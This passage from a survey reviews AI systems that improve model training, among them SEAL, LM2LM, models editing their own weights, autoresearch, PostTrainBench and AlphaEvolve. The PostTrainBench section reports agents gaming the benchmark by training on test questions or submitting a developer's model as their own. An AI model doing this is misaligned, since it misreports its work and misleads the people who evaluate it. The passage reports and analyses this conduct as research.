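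The theory behind the method gives little assurance that it will keep working on more complicated data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an argument by Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties. Suwandi (2026) also explains, in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, that a network can be close to the ideal on average and still do badly on sources that only long programs can generate. If the average shortfall is η and the shortest program for a source has K bits, the error on that source can grow in proportion to η · 2^K. At 20 bits, 2^K is about a million, and a program that generated realistic human text would surely be far longer. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments with natural data.

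### What people still chose

Self-play removed two of the six things people supply, the pretrained starting model and the human-written problems. Cowsik and colleagues still chose the transformer architecture, the next-byte objective, the tests and when to stop. They chose the reward after trying several in small experiments. They also added ten shortcuts to the programming language for patterns common in human-written programs, such as clearing a cell or adding three times its value to the next one. Generating the geometric sequence 1, 3, 9, 27 uses the second of these shortcuts. The random-program baseline had the same shortcuts, so they don't explain self-play's advantage over it, but they did make some patterns easier to find.

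Natural data also influenced training indirectly. Cowsik and colleagues chose the learning rates, batch size and strength of the drift penalty according to the learner's loss on web text and DNA, which they acknowledge as a limited leak. A network can't learn English spelling from a handful of settings, but choosing them this way can improve its scores on web text and DNA. The results on images, speech and music are therefore a cleaner test of the method.

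## Models trained to write their own updates

In every method described so far, people set the training recipe. Even in self-play pretraining, where a network writes all the data, researchers chose the reward and the learning rates. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gives a small part of this work to the model. Its method, SEAL, trains a model to write the text or choose the settings for its own fine-tuning. LM2LM (October 2026) goes further by training a model to propose changes to how other models are pretrained.

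### SEAL: two nested loops

Suppose a model has to learn a passage about a warehouse so that it can later answer questions without seeing the passage. It first writes a self-edit, which here is a list of statements that follow from the passage, such as "The warehouse holds 408 bottles". In the inner loop, researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on the self-edit, then ask it the questions without the passage. The outer loop repeats this with several self-edits per passage and trains the model to write more like the ones that helped the copy answer correctly.

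If θ is the model's weights and SE is the self-edit, the two loops are connected by

$$\theta' = \mathrm{FineTune}(\theta, \mathrm{SE}), \qquad r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta' \text{ does better on the test than } \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward r depends on the current weights as well as on the self-edit, since a list of facts is useless to a model that already knows them. Rewards from an earlier version of the model therefore become outdated, and each round needs new ones. GRPO was unstable in this setting, so Zweiger and colleagues kept the successful self-edits and fine-tuned the model on them. This method is similar to STaR, but the filter is whether the test score improved.

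### Learning facts from passages

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a dataset with human-written questions and answers. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the researchers kept the best one per passage. They then tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage, after fine-tuning on one passage at a time or on all 200 together.

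| Fine-tuning text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's statements | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's statements | 47.0 | 43.8 |

About half of the 14-point gain on single passages came from statements the model could already write before any outer-loop training. With 200 passages, the outer loop added only 2.8 points. SEAL's lead over statements from the much larger GPT-4.1, which Zweiger and colleagues emphasise, was 0.7 points on single passages, well within chance for 974 questions. The lead was clearer with 200 passages, though even the untrained model's statements beat GPT-4.1's in that setting.

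The model learned, in part, to write longer, more detailed lists. Asking for longer lists in the prompt also raised accuracy, but the outer loop then raised it further by about the same amount. Returns diminished after two rounds.

SEAL needs labels, because human-written answers determine the reward. Once trained, the model can write a self-edit for a new passage that has no questions, but it can't learn to write better self-edits from such passages. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, which would resemble *SPICE*. People also wrote the fixed template for instructing the model to list implications. In a later variation, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) had the model write its own template instead.

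### Choosing settings for ARC puzzles

Each ARC puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. In its self-edit for these puzzles, the SEAL model chooses which ready-made tools will create extra examples (by rotating or resizing the grids, for instance), the learning rate, the number of passes through the examples, and whether to train on all the text or only on the answers.

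Zweiger and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each. They then had it write five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles. Of these 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 (20%) before the outer-loop training. Without fine-tuning, the model solved none of the puzzles.

A single configuration designed by people solved all eight puzzles. This isn't surprising, because the researchers had picked puzzles that were solvable with good settings. But the model could therefore do well by learning one good configuration and using it for every puzzle, so the experiment is weak evidence that the model learned to fit its training to each one.

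### Cost per edit and forgetting

Each reward in SEAL requires fine-tuning a model and testing it, which took 30 to 45 seconds, much longer than checking a maths answer. Zweiger and colleagues repeated each test three times to reduce noise, so one round on 50 passages needed 750 fine-tuning runs and about six hours on two H100 GPUs.

Later edits also interfere with earlier ones. When Zweiger and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on up to eight passages in sequence, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it never collapsed completely. SEAL's reward doesn't discourage this decline, known as catastrophic forgetting, because the test covers only the passage the model has just learned. The researchers suggest penalising self-edits that make the model worse at earlier tasks.

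A model that rewrites only its prompt can't forget this way. *Learning to Self-Evolve* used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to revise the instructions for a second copy with frozen weights. The reward was the change in the second copy's accuracy. On database queries, that accuracy was 57.2% with the original instructions, 67.3% with the trained model's revisions, and 65.2% with GPT-5's. Training does seem to make models better at writing updates, whether the updates go into the weights or the prompt.

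### LM2LM: predicted gains in place of training runs

SEAL's loop is affordable because each fine-tuning run is short. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates what the same approach would cost for pretraining. Training a model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 GPU-hours. A typical reinforcement learning run might need to score 25,600 proposals, which would take more than 1.1 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

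In their method, LM2LM, the model being trained is Qwen3.8-27B, which acts as the proposer. It receives a small language model's reference recipe along with the results of earlier changes, and proposes another change to the architecture, the training objective or the optimisation. GPT-6 Astra turns the proposal into code. If b is the loss with the reference recipe and ℓ is the loss after the change, the gain is

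$$g = b - \ell$$

The size of the small model, its data and its training budget stay fixed. The proposer has to learn which changes suit which recipe, because the same change can help one model and hurt another. In earlier runs, changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training improved all 15 OLMo-3 models but only one of eight Marin models, whose learning rate already fell to zero.

To avoid running every proposal, Lin and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol predict the gain. They didn't train this predictor. It reads the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt and estimates how the new proposal would do. The proposer's reward is mainly

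$$r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\hat g}{\tau},\, -6,\, 6\right)$$

where ĝ is the predicted gain and τ is a typical variation in results for that model. Dividing by τ makes gains on different models comparable, and the limits at −6 and 6 keep a few extreme predictions from dominating. Proposals that take an unusual approach get a small bonus, while repeated or unworkable ones get a penalty.

### Calibration with real runs

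A proposer trained on predictions will drift towards changes that the predictor overrates. Lin and colleagues therefore paused training three times, ran the proposals with the highest predicted gains, and added the real results to the predictor's prompt. In all, they used 200 real runs to train a proposer that wrote about 24,600 proposals.

One change to the optimiser for NanoChat, a family of small models, shows why calibration was necessary. GPT-6 Sol predicted a reward of 0.7 to 1.25 for the change, but the actual reward was −1.46. The share of NanoChat proposals that included this change grew from 30% to 79% without calibration and fell to 8% with it. In a longer run, the uncalibrated predictor eventually picked the better of two proposals only 37% of the time, worse than chance, while the calibrated one did so 61% of the time.

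It is less clear whether choosing the top-rated proposals matters. When Lin and colleagues calibrated the predictor with randomly chosen proposals instead, the average gain was 10.8 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 17.1 for the standard method. But the gain was higher, at 14.8, when they gave the predictor a fixed set of 200 results at the start. They suggest that random choices can miss overrated changes or add misleading results. Chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the gap.

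### What LM2LM improved

Lin and colleagues tested the proposer on 60 cases with ordinary language models and actually ran four proposals per case. Each case paired a new combination of model and training budget with some earlier results. The table shows the average gain over the reference recipe in thousandths of a bit per byte, so a negative number means the proposals made the model worse.

| Model family | Cases | Untrained proposer | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol with 300 results | LM2LM |
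|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 29 | −10.7 | 5.5 | −1.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 | 12 | 3.5 | 20.2 | 29.8 | 67.6 |
| NanoChat | 17 | −11.3 | −1.4 | 0.7 | −1.9 |
| Marin | 2 | −8.1 | 5.9 | 16.6 | 15.2 |
| All | 60 | −7.9 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 17.1 |

The overall gain is equivalent to reducing the loss by one or two percent. Nearly four-fifths of it comes from Qwen3, which accounts for only a fifth of the cases. Without Qwen3, the averages are 4.4 for LM2LM and 3.1 for GPT-6 Sol. On NanoChat, leaving the recipe unchanged would have been better. LM2LM beat GPT-6 Sol with 300 results in only 52% of cases.

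Training clearly improved the proposer, though. The results were more consistent on 18 cases with diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. In those cases, LM2LM beat GPT-6 Sol with 300 results 72% of the time, and training cut the share of harmful proposals from 60% to 8%.

The abstract also reports that generating data cost 33% less than it did when GPT-6 Sol was given 300 results. With the cost of training the proposer included, the saving is about 6% ($56,100 compared with $60,000).

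### Larger models and later stages of training

To test transfer, Lin and colleagues trained another proposer without any Qwen3 tasks or results. Its average gain on Qwen3 models was 53.7, compared with 21.6 for GPT-6 Sol, which was given the same results from other model families. The proposer had evidently learned something that applies beyond the models it was trained on. But Qwen3 was an easy test, since every proposer in the main comparison improved on the Qwen3 reference recipe. Qwen3 also shared its training text and evaluation with OLMo-3, which remained in the training set.

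Transfer to larger models is untested. The models in the final tests had between 115 and 486 million parameters, and the proposer's training had already included models at least that large. The proposer is more than 50 times larger than the largest model tested, so the results don't show whether it could improve the recipe for a model like itself. Lin and colleagues leave post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to future work.

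LM2LM is still some way from a model improving itself. The proposer learns to improve other, much smaller models, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the proposer, using rewards from GPT-6 Sol. People also supplied the reference recipes and listed the settings the proposer could change.

### GPT-6 Astra edits a smaller model

In SEAL and LM2LM, a training algorithm changes the weights. In a November 2026 blog post, Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT described how GPT-6 Astra changed another model's weights directly. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, the target was Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers hit the 32,768-token limit.

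Astra used Python to examine the model's answers and weights, traced the repetition to two layers, and changed 131,072 of the model's about 800 million weights. The share of answers that hit the limit dropped to 33%, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra probably didn't teach the model any mathematics. When the researchers tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself, they found no significant improvement.

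Astra edited models thousands of times smaller than itself, so this isn't self-editing, as Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* points out. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who wasn't involved, says in the article that Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments in which people had done the same thing.

### A 27B model edits itself

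Two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) described an experiment in which Qwen3.5-27B had access to its own weights. In each session, the model saw its graded answers to practice problems, wrote Python code to inspect and change a copy of its weights, and could run the original and the edited copy on the same problems. Fan and colleagues blocked all the usual training algorithms. They say the method involves no training, but it changes the weights and uses labelled problems to decide which changes to keep.

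One edit shows how this works. The model compared its internal activity (the numbers passed between its layers) on 20 answers that it had finished and 20 that had run out of tokens. The average difference gave a direction u, and the model weakened that direction in two matrices of layer 8:

$$W' = W - 0.05\, u u^{\top} W$$

Here W is a weight matrix that produces part of the layer's output, and the formula removes 5% of the component of W's output along u. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 new problems with eight answers each.

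Fan and colleagues then added a check on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit an edit. In the first eight sessions with this check, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% and another raised it to 61.3%, both statistically significant gains. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), written by the outlet's automated newsroom, puts the third gain at 0.5 points and reports finding no independent replication by 26 November.

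Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so each submitted edit replaced the previous one and the gains did not accumulate. Fan and colleagues' statement that the model "keeps getting better" over the sessions is therefore misleading. The three edits came in ascending order of accuracy, but three unrelated edits would do that one time in six. It is still unknown whether an edited model could edit itself again and improve further.

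The best edit added 0.5 to one parameter in every linear-attention layer, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times without answering. As with Astra's edit, much of the gain seems to come from letting the model finish answers it could already work out. That is useful, but most of a language model's weaknesses probably can't be fixed by changing one parameter.

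### Repairing a damaged copy

In a second test, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong random noise, which reduced accuracy on 200 new problems from 58.5% to zero. They told the model only that some values in the copy were corrupted. The model found a weight 1,397 times larger than the typical one in its matrix, and limited extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. Accuracy recovered to 33.0%. Changing only the damaged matrix would have restored it to 55.0%, so the other 19 changes lowered accuracy overall.

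Fan and colleagues' comparison to a doctor who falls ill and treats themself is inexact, because the undamaged model did all the reasoning and the damaged copy only supplied the weights and test answers. The noise was also unusually easy to find, because no other matrix of the kind the model inspected had a weight more than about 162 times the typical size.

They also claim that self-editing "emerges with scale". The 2B version of Qwen3.5 made no edits, and the 4B and 9B versions broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights. The repair test partly supports the claim, since only the 27B model recovered any accuracy. The evidence is weaker for improving an undamaged model. When all four sizes had a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, the 27B model also failed and withdrew its edit. It succeeded only with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which made each test faster and left time for more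 tests.

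## Agents that tune training against a fixed score

Fan and colleagues let a model edit its own weights, but they chose the problems used to score each edit. In much of automated research, people likewise fix the scoring method and the budget, and an agent (a language model that can run code and use other tools) chooses the training recipe, usually for a different and much smaller model. The agent proposes a change, trains the model, measures the result, and keeps the change only if the score improves.

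### One script, one score, five minutes

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published a minimal version of this loop called autoresearch in March 2026. Only three files matter, according to *autoresearch* (An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, 2026). The agent edits the first, a script that contains a small language model, its optimiser and the training loop. It must not change the second, because that file prepares the data and measures the result. People write the third, which contains plain-text instructions for the agent.

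Each experiment trains the model for five minutes and then measures its loss on validation text, which the model hasn't trained on. The loss is in bits per byte, so the agent can't lower it just by splitting the text into different tokens. The fixed time makes very different changes comparable, such as a larger model that may learn more from each example but gets through fewer of them. If the loss falls, the next experiment starts from the changed script. Otherwise the agent restores the previous version. One GPU can run about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

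Karpathy ran the loop for about two days on nanochat, his own small-model project. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) reports that the agent found them on a 12-layer model, that their benefits added up, and that they also worked on a 24-layer model. The time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

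*The Dawn of Autonomous ML* describes one accepted change that corrected an oversight in Karpathy's code. In a language model, attention sets how much each word draws on the words before it. It gives each earlier word a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Nanochat normalised the quantities behind these scores, which kept the scores in a narrow range and spread the attention too evenly. The agent added a multiplier that widens the range, so the model can put more weight on the words that matter. In a simplified case with two words scoring 1 and 0, the weights are 73% and 27%. Multiplying both scores by 3 changes the weights to 95% and 5%.

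### Tuning settings or finding ideas

Critics told Karpathy he had reinvented AutoML, a family of methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to search automatically for good settings and network designs. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. The attention multiplier partly supports him, because a conventional search could have found the right value for it only if somebody had already included a multiplier among the settings.

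Still, Karpathy acknowledged that without more specific instructions the agent mostly did something like ordinary tuning. For a second round, he told it to look for ideas in another project on fast training. It then wrote new architectural components, some of which helped, and the training time fell further, to 1.65 hours. The agent could therefore do more than adjust numbers, but it borrowed from a project that people had written and Karpathy had pointed it to.

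### How many improvements are luck?

Keeping every change that lowers the loss has a statistical weakness. Two runs of the same training code can end with slightly different losses, so a useless change will sometimes look like an improvement. Suppose that none of 700 changes had any effect and the measured losses varied only by chance. The first change would have a one in two chance of beating the original result, the second would have a one in three chance of beating both earlier results, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is then

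$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{701} \approx 6.1$$

About six useless changes would pass, and the best recorded loss would look roughly three standard deviations better than the original. Accepting such changes is one way to overfit to a fixed score. Another is to find a change that helps only with this text, this GPU or this five-minute limit. An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement lists the lack of any variance analysis among the project's limitations.

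Karpathy's test on the larger model answers much of this objection, because changes that had only looked good by luck would be unlikely to shorten a different model's training by 11%. But he tested the twenty changes together, so several of them may have contributed nothing. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, reported a 19% gain on a company model after 37 experiments overnight. That figure is harder to judge without a similar test.

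### PostTrainBench

Autoresearch starts from a working script. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a larger job and less to start from. Each agent had to train a base model to do well on a target benchmark, with internet access and ten hours on a single H100 GPU. It got no training data, starter code or settings. The study paired four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B) with seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

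In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at writing Python functions. The base model got none of the first 20 test problems right. Opus found a public dataset of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test, and began training on 203,178 examples. This training was on course to go well past the ten-hour limit when it timed out. With under four hours left, Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the resulting model solved 28.7% of the problems. A final round of training on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The whole job took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for using Opus.

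The table shows average percentages over the four base models. Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the March 2026 paper. The "with examples" column is for untrained models given a few worked examples in the prompt, and the last column is for the versions that the models' developers trained and released.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
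| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
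| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The average gives more weight to benchmarks where the developers' versions improved less over the base models. As a result, the share of the overall gap between the two that an agent closes equals the average share it closes across the seven benchmarks. Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap.

Most of that gain required little new ability. A base model often fails because it answers in the wrong format. On GPQA, the untrained models scored 8.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and Opus brought them up to about 25%. Function calling also depends heavily on exact format. Together, the two benchmarks account for about 60% of the overall gain. Without function calling, the weighted average is 18.9 for the models that Opus trained and 19.4 for untrained models with examples in the prompt. The comparison is a little unfair to Opus, since most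 tests of its models included no examples, but it suggests that ten hours of training achieved about as much as adding examples to the prompt, on average across the other six benchmarks.

Rank and colleagues expected this. They predicted that agents would reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers, and that going further would probably require reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's outputs, or new methods.

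### Scores by November 2026

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and the conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. The newest results are in *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), which presents a competing method. It reports these figures for existing agents, with Qwen3-4B as the base model.

| Agent's model | AIME | Arena-Hard | BFCL | GPQA | GSM8K | HealthBench | HumanEval | Weighted average |
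|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.4 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.7 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 27.6 | 59.8 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 46.0 | 33.2 | 64.0 | 20.9 | 46.3 | 27.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 16.1 | 76.4 | 34.9 | 58.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.7 | 37.2 | 47.0 | 27.7 | 51.5 | 32.6 | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.0 | 13.6 | 93.5 | 30.5 | 75.0 | 27.5 | 56.1 | 36.5 |
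| Developer's version | 26.7 | 49.2 | 84.0 | 33.3 | 82.2 | 29.6 | 70.1 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap on this model. The increase from Opus 4.6's 36% is too large to dismiss, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the earlier one covers four base models. The improvement goes beyond formatting, since the trained models now solve 15% of the AIME problems and three-quarters of the school mathematics problems. About 70% of the remaining gap comes from creative writing and competition mathematics. The agents are also erratic, with Kimi K3 producing one model that was good at health advice and another that couldn't call a single function correctly.

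Even a score of 44.8 wouldn't mean that an agent had matched Qwen's developers, because an agent trains a separate model for each benchmark. The developers' version is one model that is scored on all seven and also has to handle ordinary conversation, many languages and safety. This difference also explains how agents sometimes beat the developers on a single task. In the March results, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. Rank and colleagues count another win on GPQA, by 33% to 31%, but this is weak evidence. The test has 448 questions, so a two-point difference is well within chance, and the 33% is the best result from many agents and runs.

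### What the agents tried, and what limited them

Agents were free to use any training algorithm, but nearly all relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, always GRPO and always after fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 used it on a third of its tasks, and Opus 4.6 on 3%. The agents spent most of their effort revising the data and settings, often through several versions of the same script. This fits the criticism of autoresearch that agents left to themselves mostly tune a familiar method.

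The ten-hour computing limit didn't always constrain the agents, either. Opus 4.5's results stopped improving after about five hours, and several agents finished within two or three. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth. Money was hardly an obstacle, since a full set of 28 runs with Opus 4.6 cost at most about $1,600, including the GPU.

The software that connects the model to its tools made a large difference. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own agent software and 7.7% in an open-source alternative, almost the same as with no training. Later work has concentrated on this software. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by organising the agent's work. For example, DataMaster keeps a tree of attempts at preparing data and a record of what worked,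 and AutoTrainess separates planning, data preparation, training and evaluation into explicit steps. People designed these procedures, so part of the progress on the benchmark comes from human decisions about how an agent should do research.

### Runs that raised the score without improving the model

Some runs raised the score without making the model better at the task. In most of these, the agent trained the model on test questions or close copies of them. In one, the agent submitted the developer's finished model instead of its own. The rules forbid both, so another language model reviews the code and data from each run, and any run it flags receives the untrained base model's score.

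This takes away the benefit of a violation but adds no penalty. An agent whose training has failed would get the base score anyway, so it loses nothing if it is caught. The reviewing model can also miss violations, which inflates an agent's average, or raise false alarms, which lowers it.

The review flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs, more than for any other agent. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking, since Opus 4.6 also had the highest score. Their results don't support this well, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, only 1.6 points behind, and had no flagged runs.

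An agent can also overfit more subtly, without breaking any rules. In the Gemma example, Opus 4.5 tested its intermediate models on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so the final score must be based largely on problems that had already guided the agent's decisions. This makes little difference when the agent is choosing between two or three trained versions, but it could make much more when there are 700, as in autoresearch.

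### AlphaEvolve and the value of one percent

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, tunes programs in much the same way but keeps many candidates at once. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. One of the programs it tuned was a kernel (a low-level routine that runs directly on the chip) for multiplying large matrices, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices into blocks. Google DeepMind reports that the kernel ran 23% faster on average and that Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

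The two figures differ because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. A 23% increase in speed cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%. That saved 1% of total training time, so the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the total, and no speedup of the kernel could save more than that 5%.

A 1% reduction in training time would save $1 million on a run that cost $100 million, and every later run that used the kernel would also be 1% cheaper. Small reductions also compound, so 69 separate improvements of 1% would halve the training time. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it sped up training for the family of models it depends on.

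But that feedback is weak, because a faster kernel lets Google train the same Gemini sooner or more cheaply without making it any better at designing kernels. The benefit to the next AlphaEvolve depends on what Google does with the computing time it saves.

AlphaEvolve's result has one clear advantage over autoresearch's because its quick test measures almost exactly what matters in production. An evaluator can time a kernel and check its output in moments, without training a model, using matrices the same size as those in the real run. A change to the architecture or the data can't be tested this way, because its effect appears only after training.

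### ASI-Evolve on architectures, data and algorithms

ASI-Evolve, a system published in March 2026, addresses those harder cases. It extends the evolutionary loop with a store of knowledge from human research, which informs the proposals, and an analyser that turns each experiment's results into lessons for later ones. The researchers applied it to three parts of the recipe.

| Part of the recipe | Baseline | Reported gain |
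|---|---|---|
| Architecture | DeltaNet, a human-designed alternative to standard attention | 0.97 points for the best design |
| Pretraining data | The data before the system's improvements | 3.96 points on average |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | GRPO | Up to 12.5 points on one set of competition problems |

It is impressive that the same loop worked on three quite different problems, but the sizes of the gains are less certain. The search found 105 architectures that beat the baselines, and the 0.97 lead is for the best one, so luck has probably inflated it somewhat. The 12.5-point gain is also the largest of several results. On OlympiadBench, another mathematics benchmark, the reported advantage over GRPO was only about 5 points. The data result is an average over many benchmarks, so it is less likely to be inflated in this way.

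### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic tests its models by giving them code that trains a small language model and asking them to make it run as fast as possible. The score is the speed-up over the original code. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved about 3x in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52x in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

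In eleven months, the models went from slightly below what a person can do in a day to far above it. But 52x doesn't mean that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as a skilled programmer, because the reference covers only the time a person needs to reach 4x, not how far a person could get in a month. The size of the speed-up also depends on how inefficient the original code was. Frontier laboratories have already spent years optimising their training code, so a speed-up close to 52x is unlikely there. AlphaEvolve's 1% is a more realistic guide to the gains left in a well-optimised system, although a much better agent might find more.

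The task is more useful for comparing models with each other. Rank and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark that was also based on speeding up the training of a small GPT-2 model. In 2025, the best agents tested on it recovered only 46% of the speed-up people had achieved, even with hints. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but both involve work at which agents were recently worse than people.

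### From tuning to self-improvement

These results show that agents can improve training when someone else defines what counts as improvement. Whether this is self-improvement depends partly on which model benefits. In PostTrainBench and, as Kahn points out, in autoresearch, the model that benefits is much smaller than the one doing the research, as in LM2LM, and nothing the small model learns makes the agent better at its next experiment.

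Karpathy expects the method to work on large models too. He said every frontier laboratory would use it, with many agents tuning small models and promoting the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. He conceded that his agent had only 630 lines of code to work with and that a frontier laboratory has vastly more, but called the rest "just engineering".

This is difficult because experiments take so much compute. In Karpathy's run, about one change in 35 was an improvement. At five minutes each, 35 experiments take about three hours. Lin and colleagues needed 45 GPU-hours to train one model with 486 million parameters, so 35 experiments of that size would take nearly 1,600 GPU-hours. A frontier model takes thousands of times more compute to train than a model of that size. This search is therefore practical only on small models, which is why Karpathy's plan promotes only the best ideas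 to larger ones.

Promotion works if changes that help small models also help large ones. The twenty nanochat changes passed that test, but only for a doubling in depth within the same family. In the LM2LM experiments, the same change to the learning rate helped every OLMo-3 model but hardly any Marin models, which is more reason to doubt that changes transfer. Lin and colleagues also found that even strong models have difficulty choosing what to try. When GPT-6 Sol proposed changes to ordinary language models without seeing earlier results from other models, 52.5% of its proposals made the loss worse. An agent that is wrong this often can still make progress when each failed experiment takes five minutes, but at frontier scale it would waste a great deal of money.

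Short runs can also mislead because a setting that makes a model learn faster in the first five minutes may leave it worse off after a month. A loop that scores only five-minute runs will select for such settings. Karpathy's changes still helped a larger model that trained for nearly two hours, but a frontier run is far longer. Human researchers usually address this by measuring performance at several model sizes and training lengths and extrapolating the trend. An agent could do the same, but it would need more experiments for each idea.

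Even if the gains survive at scale, the loop keeps improving the same score. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement and expect it to converge. In open-ended self-improvement, by contrast, a system also changes how it judges improvement. They also describe "scientific amnesia", where results improve from one research campaign to the next but knowledge of method doesn't accumulate. Autoresearch fits this description fairly well, because after two days the agent leaves a better script and a log, but its own weights are unchanged.

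*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* addresses that last problem. Its system generates many post-training tasks and records how agents carry them out, and these records are used to train a model to be better at post-training. This comes closer to self-improvement than tuning a small model does, because the model that learns is the one that does the research. However, the tasks still come with a score, which many questions in AI research lack.

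## Agents given an open research question

Some research questions come with a score but no obvious method, and others have no score at all. An agent given such a question has to choose its own hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and decide when the evidence is good enough. Four studies published in 2026 gave agents such questions. Two, both from Anthropic's fellowship programme, still used a score to judge the result. In the other two, the agents had to write a research paper, and human experts judged its quality.

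### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI models that are more capable than they are. The weak-to-strong problem is a small-scale version of this. A weak model labels some training examples, often wrongly, and a strong model trains on those labels. The aim is to get the strong model to do as well as it would have done with correct labels. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

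$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the student's accuracy after training on the weak labels, and c is its accuracy after training on correct ones. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, and the student reaches 65% with weak labels and 80% with correct ones, the PGR is 0.25.

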